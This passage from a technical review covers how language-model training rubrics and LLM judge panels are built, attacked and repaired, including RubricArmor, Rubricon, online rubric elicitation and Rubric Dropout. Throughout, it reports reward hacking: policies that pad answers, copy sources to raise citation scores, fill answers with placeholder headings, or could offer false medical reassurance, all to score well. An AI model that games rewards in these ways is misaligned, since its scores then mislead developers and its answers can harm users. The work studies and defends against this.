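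Developers who have labeled items can also use them to build a better panel. A weaker judge can be worth including if it makes mistakes on different items from the others. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models in their pool and replaced at most two. The models they removed ranked among the top six individually, and the replacements ranked fifteenth or lower. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate, and the study's measure of error diversity rose by 25 to 56 percent.

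### Different models, prompts and information

The easiest way to diversify a panel is to use different models. This can reveal an ignored consideration if at least one model takes it into account without being prompted to. The evidence on shared errors suggests that this will often fail, particularly for considerations that are rare in the text all the models learn from. Even when one model does catch the problem, the rule for combining judgments has to let that model's judgment affect the panel's verdict.

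Different prompts can make judges use knowledge they already have, as Zhu and Lazar found with moral dilemmas. For example, one judge of a city plan could look only for effects on people who refuse to move, and another only for effects after 2050. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes ChatEval, a 2023 system that gives each judge a different persona and has the judges debate before combining their verdicts.

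Rewording the question does not have this effect. Kohli reran the whole panel with a reworded prompt and with the possible answers in reverse order, and it counted as 2.15 to 2.17 votes, almost the same as before. When the judges reasoned step by step, the count fell to 1.94. But in each run all nine judges had the same prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each judge had a different job. Kohli mentions personas as an untested possibility. Personas are already useful for listing concerns, but they cannot supply facts the model doesn't know.

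Of the three kinds of diversity, giving judges different information has the best chance of exposing something that every model ignores because the relevant fact is missing. A judge that reads only the city plan may be unable to tell that the aquifer refills more slowly than the city will pump it. It would learn this from a hydrologist's report, and another judge would learn from interviews with residents how many people would refuse to move.

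The strongest evidence comes from Zhou and Lin, who gave the same three judges a trusted reference for each claim. Unanimous acceptance of false claims fell to zero for wrong numbers and wrong names, and from 10 to zero on the 190 false scientific claims. These references were unusually good because they came from the benchmarks. When a simple search program had to find the evidence, checking every claim the majority had accepted still cut acceptance of false claims from 21.1 percent to about 2 percent. But it also cut acceptance of true claims from 59.5 percent to about 30 percent, because the program often missed the supporting evidence.

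Zhou and Lin gave all the judges the same reference. If only one judge of the city plan had the hydrologist's report, the panel could end up with the scores for Plan D, and the median would discard the one informed score. It would be safer to show the report to every judge once one of them has raised the problem. Each judge would also need an instruction to weigh later generations, because a judge could know that the aquifer will run dry and still give no weight to the people who will need the water.

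Someone also has to decide which information to provide. A developer who never thinks of groundwater will not ask for a hydrologist's report, so material that affected people choose may reveal more than the developer's references. Even accurate references can distract judges from other faults. In one of Zhou and Lin's tests, the false claims contradicted themselves, so a judge could reject them by reading carefully. The panel accepted 1.3 percent of these claims without references and 13.8 percent with them, perhaps because the judges compared each claim with its source instead of checking whether it made sense.

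## Trials of repairing rubrics before and during training

If nobody can write a complete rubric at the first attempt, developers can look for gaps and repair them before or during training. Many of the trials measure success by the score on another rubric, usually one that experts wrote. The medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues showed that such a score can rise while answers get worse, so a repair also needs support from a measure that doesn't depend on a list of criteria.

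### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to look for answers that satisfy the rubric without doing the task, before training starts. The method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a model writes from the user's request. An attacker writes a complete answer meant to pass every criterion but fail the task, and states what is wrong with it. A verifier checks that the answer passes. A quality judge then sees the request, the answer and the claimed fault, but not the rubric, and decides whether the fault is real and serious.

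If a bad answer passes every criterion in the rubric, a repair model makes the smallest change that would catch the fault. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs up to seven times, or until three rounds in a row bring no accepted change. In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the location.

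Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. The repaired rubrics favored the better answer in 77.1 percent of pairs, compared with 70.1 percent for unrepaired ones and 74.0 percent for the method from *Chasing the Tail*, which compares strong answers. Repair barely lengthened the rubrics (from an average of 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark), so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

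Asking a model what its rubric lacks is a much weaker repair than making it exploit the rubric by writing a bad answer. Accuracy was 71.7 percent when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8 percent when it wrote an answer that satisfied the rubric without trying to make the answer bad.

However, the same model played the attacker, the quality judge, the repairer and the reviewer. If it gives no weight to later generations, it is unlikely to attack a city rubric by proposing to sell the groundwater, and if it does, it may not call the sale a serious fault. More than half of the rubrics stopped changing early, which means the model had run out of faults it could find and recognize. Other faults may have remained.

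### One repair cycle, step by step

*Rubricon* uses similar attacks but also looks for omissions in answers that are meant to be good. One of its examples is a question from someone in a Nigerian village, who asks whether lidocaine, a local anesthetic, is available there, or whether they need to travel or could use a traditional remedy. The repair went as follows:

1. A model wrote five rubrics. The system kept the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It had 19 criteria, including a warning that traditional remedies can't replace lidocaine for stitches or pulling teeth.
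2. The other four drafts supplied five more criteria, such as using simple language.
3. The model wrote the worst plausible answer that would still pass. A reviewer who saw only the question and this answer listed its faults, which led to three new criteria. One requires an answer to distinguish numbing creams that people can buy from injections that only a trained person should give.
4. The model wrote a good answer that met every criterion, and a reviewer listed what it still lacked. This added two criteria. An answer should name a local source of help, such as a mission clinic, and should say not to delay emergency care while looking for lidocaine nearby.
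5. A pruning step removed four criteria, three of them new, which left 25.

To test the rubric, the researchers ranked eight models' answers with it and with one that physicians had written. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.63 for the first draft, fell to 0.53 after the additions and rose to 0.68 after pruning. Some additions had made the rubric worse, as had one of the original criteria, which required any mention of lidocaine's status as an essential medicine to be correct. But the verifier failed an answer that never mentioned the subject.

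Across four benchmarks, the average correlation rose from 0.364 to 0.408 after one cycle and 0.428 after two, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. In the first cycle, writing bad and good answers raised the correlation from 0.362 to 0.395, while borrowing criteria from other drafts didn't raise it. Having more candidate criteria was not enough, as with the due diligence system that found most expert criteria but ranked many too low to keep.

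The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench questions, using either these rubrics or those from the best competing method. On 500 other questions, the policy trained with these rubrics scored 0.739 against the physicians' criteria, compared with 0.708 for the other policy. The order was the same with two other verifiers. The physicians' criteria are also a rubric, so the higher score doesn't show that the answers improved overall.

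### Criteria from the policy's own answers

A rubric that survives every attack before training may still fail against a trick the policy discovers later. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds criteria at every training step. For each question, it pairs answers from the current policy with answers from a control model, either the original model or the policy from the previous step. A separate model, o3-mini, describes how each pair differs and turns the important differences into weighted criteria. Eight pairs produce about eight new criteria, which join a human-written rubric for that step.

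Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training. If the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria, the error in each update is at most

G × (total weight of the unlisted criteria)

where G measures how sensitive the policy's output probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Suppose a city rubric omits freedom to refuse and later generations, each with a weight of 1. Adding freedom lowers the limit from 2G to G. The actual error may fall by less, and the limit falls only if the new criterion is something people care about and has the right weight.

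The instructions to o3-mini require every criterion to be based on one of the two answers. If the answers are city plans and neither mentions groundwater, o3-mini can't add a criterion about it. If the original model used to mention groundwater and the policy has gradually stopped, comparing the policy's answers with the original model's could reveal the loss. Comparing them with answers from the previous training step probably would not, because the two versions would be almost identical.

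*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses evolving rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches for sources and writes research reports. Before training, a model writes permanent criteria for each question from documents it finds online. During training, it reads the latest reports from the model being trained and adds criteria that reward new strengths or penalize bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to get a better citation score. To keep the list short, the system deletes any added criterion on which all the current reports score the same, then keeps only the remaining ones on which scores vary most.

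Searching gives the rubric writer facts it might not know. After 500 steps with fixed rubrics, policies averaged 56.7 on four benchmarks when the criteria came from a search and 55.6 when they came from the model's memory, up from 54.7 before this training. In longer runs, leaving out the evolving criteria lowered scores by up to 2 points. All four benchmarks use rubrics that people wrote or checked, so these gains were themselves measured with rubrics, though not the ones used in training. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward during training did not always mean a higher benchmark score.

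### Results from overall comparisons

The trials of RubricArmor and online elicitation offer better evidence because both used AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which compare whole answers. Both trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the share of comparisons each policy won against a fixed reference model. The second AlpacaEval column adjusts for judges' preference for longer answers.

| Study | Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
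|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | No further training | 27.7% | 28.9% | 50.8% |
| | Unrepaired rubric | 32.9% | 30.2% | 52.0% |
| | Rubric refined by comparing strong answers | 40.0% | 31.9% | 56.7% |
| | RubricArmor | 39.6% | 33.6% | 56.7% |
| Rezaei and colleagues | No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| | Overall rating | 42.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
| | Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
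| | Same rubric plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| | Same rubric plus elicited criteria (original model as control) | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| | Same rubric plus elicited criteria (previous policy as control) | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Both repairs beat the unrepaired rubric in every column. If they had improved the listed qualities by worsening others that the judge weighs equally, the win rates should not have risen. The results therefore suggest a smaller total loss, at least in the qualities a judge detects when comparing two answers.

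Adjusting for length makes the gains much smaller. Training on the human-written rubric raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points but did not raise the length-adjusted rate, so the policy may mostly have learned to write longer responses. Elicited criteria raised the adjusted rate by 2.4 to 3.5 points. A fixed set of general requirements from the earlier checklist study raised it by 2.3 points, so much of the benefit may be available without writing new criteria at each step.

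RubricArmor's advantage also varies. With Qwen3-4B, the adjusted win rate was 42.4 percent with repaired rubrics and 41.7 percent with unrepaired ones. GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons, and GPT-4.1-mini was the verifier during training. The policy may therefore have learned some preferences the two models share.

### Credit for missing content

A criterion offers little protection if the verifier gives credit for content that isn't there. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) collected 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion, then had a model delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0 percent of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8 percent. In one case, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. An answer that only says guidelines differ between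 regions gets credit.

Fan and Yoon's judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content. Only the lowest score counts. After each stage of training, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails, without letting a minor criterion outweigh an essential one.

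It also rewrites vague criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Each rewrite has to keep the original requirement and bring verdicts closer to those of a reference panel. These conditions stop the rubric from drifting toward what the policy already does, but they also prevent the system from adding new considerations. For example, it could sharpen a city's criterion on coercion but could not add one on later generations.

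On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with fixed answers, the method raised accuracy over standard rubric training from 72.4 to 78.4 percent for one model, from 70.0 to 76.8 for another and from 51.6 to 72.0 for a third. Because the answers are fixed, these gains can't be an artifact of grading with another rubric. But the best of three other training algorithms, none of which adapted the rubric, reached 76.6, 76.6 and 70.8 percent. Each configuration was run only once, so it is hard to attribute more than a small improvement to the rubric changes. The PubMedQA rubrics also contained the correct answer, so this is a weak test of repairing an omission.

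### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the rubric unchanged but hides a new random subset of its criteria at each training step and scores all answers to a question on the rest. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary then earns credit for organization only on the steps that keep that criterion, which weakens the incentive for the habit.

Every 20 steps, the researchers had the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) score the policy's answers to questions from other benchmarks. They tracked the gap between the two scores and the overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. A steady gap could mean that the training judge is lenient, but constant leniency can't explain why its score keeps rising while the stronger judge's score falls.

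Without dropout, the scores separated in this way. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the gap between the scores grew from 29 to 44 points. The table compares this policy, Qwen3-8B, with one for which dropout hid about half of the criteria. All rows except the first are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half hidden | Science, full rubric | Science, half hidden |
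|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge's highest score | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Stronger judge's later score | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Gap between judges, in points | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Overclaim fraction | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points with the full rubric. Stopping near the peak would have preserved more of the score, though a developer needs a second judge to know when the score peaks. Hiding 60 percent of the medical criteria gave a later score of 27.7 percent, slightly worse than hiding none.

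The medical gain could be due to chance, because nearly every configuration had only one run. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medicine. Its later score was 23.2 percent with the full rubric, and 26.2 and 23.1 percent in two runs with dropout. The science result is more convincing because dropout helped at all three model sizes.

The method works less well when criteria nearly duplicate each other. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has an even chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only one time in eight. Hiding similar criteria together raised the stronger judge's later score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the largest gain came from the 4-billion-parameter medical runs that varied so much.

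Dropout can't directly protect a consideration that appears in no criterion. The city rubric from earlier has five criteria, and Plans A and C differ on two of them, income and forced participation. Hiding two criteria at a time gives ten possible subsets. Plan C wins under six, Plan A wins under three, and they tie under one. Because no criterion covers later generations, they affect none of the ten results.

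The mathematics in *Rubric Dropout* supports the same conclusion. Before the training algorithm rescales the scores, hiding criteria only multiplies each answer's average advantage over the others by a constant. It also adds noise, mostly to answers whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Selling groundwater could raise income, health and satisfaction at once, so the plan would keep much of its advantage whichever criteria were hidden. Dropout helps least when a city sacrifices an unlisted consideration to improve everything on the list.

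It may still help indirectly. Late in science training with the full rubric, answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all reached the length limit. Cutting this filler would help readers even if no criterion mentioned it. But both judges in the study score answers against written criteria, so their scores can't show whether other qualities improved or declined.

### Gaps that a reviewer does not recognize

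A model can find only the omissions it is able to recognize, and its instructions can narrow what it looks for. The reviewer in *Rubricon* must not ask for caveats about "facts or scenarios the user did not describe", which keeps remote possibilities out of a medical rubric. If a city asks only for higher incomes and better health, the same rule might lead the reviewer to overlook people not yet born, although its instructions allow ethical points that are relevant to the request. Developers could test this by deleting a known criterion from an expert rubric and checking whether the repair restores it.

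Repairs can also remove protection. In another *Rubricon* example, a user's friend is having a severe allergic reaction to peanuts. The pruning step removed seven criteria, all beginning with "Does not", including one against saying the friend can safely stay at home. Pruning raised the correlation with the physicians' ranking from 0.42 to 0.93, and the researchers think some of these faults are unlikely to appear in future answers. That is reasonable for ranking ordinary answers, but in training, a policy could begin to offer false reassurance if doing so raised its score on other criteria and no remaining criterion penalized it.

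Shao and colleagues' rule for deleting criteria carries a similar risk. Once the policy stops copying its sources, a criterion against copying no longer separates the reports, so the system drops it. The policy could then copy again until the rubric writer detects it. Keeping prohibitions permanently would avoid this but require more checks.

Giving more weight to the criteria that currently separate answers can also backfire. In the medical test from *Rubric Dropout*, the stronger judge gave a method that did this a final score of 27.0 percent, below the 28.2 percent for the unchanged rubric. The researchers suspect that these are often the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

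The timing of revisions also matters. The theorem on revising a proxy assumes the system changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Rezaei and colleagues add criteria at every step, while Fan and Yoon wait until the end of a training stage. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a system that revises the rubric when the reward stays saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes well between answers. This could be too late to fix some omissions, since Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy got worse long before it had earned all the available reward.

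A rubric from the end of training may not suit a policy at the start either. Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard before Fan and Yoon trained it and 13.0 after they trained it with their changing rubric. When they started again and used the final rubric throughout, it scored 9.0, less than the 10.6 from standard training on the original rubric. These are single runs, but they suggest that developers can't rely on a rubric repaired during one training run to work in the next.
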